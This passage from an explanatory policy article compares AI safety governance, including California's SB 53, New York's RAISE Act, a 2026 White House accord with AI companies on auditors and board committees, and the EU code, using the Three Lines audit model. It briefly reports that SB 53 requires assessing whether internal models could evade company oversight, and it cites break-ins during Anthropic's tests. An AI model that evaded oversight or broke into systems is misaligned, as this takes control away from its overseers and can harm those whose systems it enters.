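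According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the internal governance that ensures staff follow the framework. The company chooses the thresholds and the governance structure. It doesn't need a second line or an internal audit unit, but it breaks the law if it ignores its own framework.

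The law also covers models that a company uses internally. Developers must assess the risk that such a model will evade the company's oversight, and must send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Covering internal use matters because a model can do harm before release, as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests showed.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. That version also set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people. The final law lowered that threshold to 50 but dropped the audit requirement, so developers need only describe how they use outside assessors.

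California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation. A company with a turnover of €500m could face a fine of €15m under the EU's rules. Companies have a reason to promise little in California, because the state penalises them for breaking promises they write themselves. Publication partly offsets this incentive, since critics can compare companies' frameworks.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3m for repeat violations.

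*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasons for it, and public bodies check their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The report also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models. Without it, California could verify little of what companies claim. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic and another to the state office that receives the assessments, and both organisations have a direct interest in these decisions.

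### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. xAI belongs to SpaceX, so later announcements name SpaceX instead.

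The accord has four layers, which correspond only roughly to the Three Lines model:

| Layer | Closest role | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models in training and use | First line | What counts as "robust" |
| Internal team that checks the controls and has faults fixed | Second or third line | Whether the team is independent of management |
| External auditor or evaluator | External assurance | Who qualifies, and what they must examine |
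| Independent board committee | Governing body | What it must do about a serious finding |

The internal team is the hardest to place among the three lines. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) refers to "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is the third line. But the team must also ensure that staff fix any faults, which is a manager's job. A team that does both will audit repairs it supervised, but if the team belongs to management instead, the company has no third line.

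The accord also doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, set a limit on it or challenge the estimate. The internal team and the external auditor both check whether controls are "operating as intended". An AI company could therefore satisfy the accord with controls that work as designed but are too weak for the danger, much as HBOS's risk staff checked the approval process but not the loans.

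The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some after meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

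Companies may hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors will apply. Audits also have no completion deadline, so the committee could review compliance in January without an auditor's report.

The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no rules for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require companies to publish audit results. A company could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow task and announce that it had passed. Critics quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* say the accord also does not define "alignment".

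### Can a voluntary pledge work?

Supporters of the accord see its flexibility as an advantage. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that specialist auditors can find faults before they harm anyone, and that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the problems of government licensing. Audit records could later help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. A general duty to have working controls may also last longer than detailed technical rules, which could be out of date within months.

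Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, argues the opposite in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and Martin notes that nobody can prove a company has broken a promise worded like that. This is a little harsh, because the accord ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", and the December dates are more specific.

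Martin's argument about money is stronger. Companies will move staff and computing power from capabilities to safety only if safety is as profitable, and the accord does not change how profitable either is. Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy lead interviewed in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), replies that companies need the public's trust to sell their products. That gives them a good reason to prevent failures that customers notice, but a weaker reason to prevent catastrophes, because a company running a 1% yearly risk will usually look as safe to its customers as one running a 0.01% risk.

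Mehta also explains how the pledge could acquire some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which could include breaking a public promise. This would work best for specific promises. The FTC could easily establish that a company had not hired an auditor by 31 December, but it would struggle to prove that controls were not "robust" or that a company had never "aimed" to hold a meeting. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to change the practice, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

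The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates, and that the agency is already investigating several AI companies. He should know what the companies promised, but he would be enforcing a scheme his own task force helped to shape. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, doubts the agency will seriously pursue executives who have private lunches with the president. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she calls the pledge "laughably toothless" and argues that officials should use existing laws against hacking, deception and defective products.

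Those laws can punish a company for a break-in or a faulty product, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make it more careful. They offer weaker protection against the worst outcomes, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The Cato commentary raises the concern that the accord places no limits on how the government may punish a company that breaks it. The accord also doesn't explain whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action, or what happens if a new developer refuses to sign.

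The table compares what the three instruments require:

| Question | EU Code | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate likelihood? | Yes, in words or numbers | Must assess catastrophic risk, but no probability needed | No |
| Set a tolerance? | Yes, at a level the company chooses and justifies | Capability thresholds of the company's choice | No |
| Separate the lines? | Separate duties, but an internal audit unit is optional | No set structure | Partly, with an internal checking team and a board committee |
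| Obtain independent assurance? | External model tests, with exemptions; wider assurance "as appropriate" | No, but must describe any use of outside assessors | External auditor, with no rules on independence |
| Answer to anyone? | European Commission, with fines up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | State attorney general, with penalties up to $1m per violation | No penalties of its own; possible FTC action |
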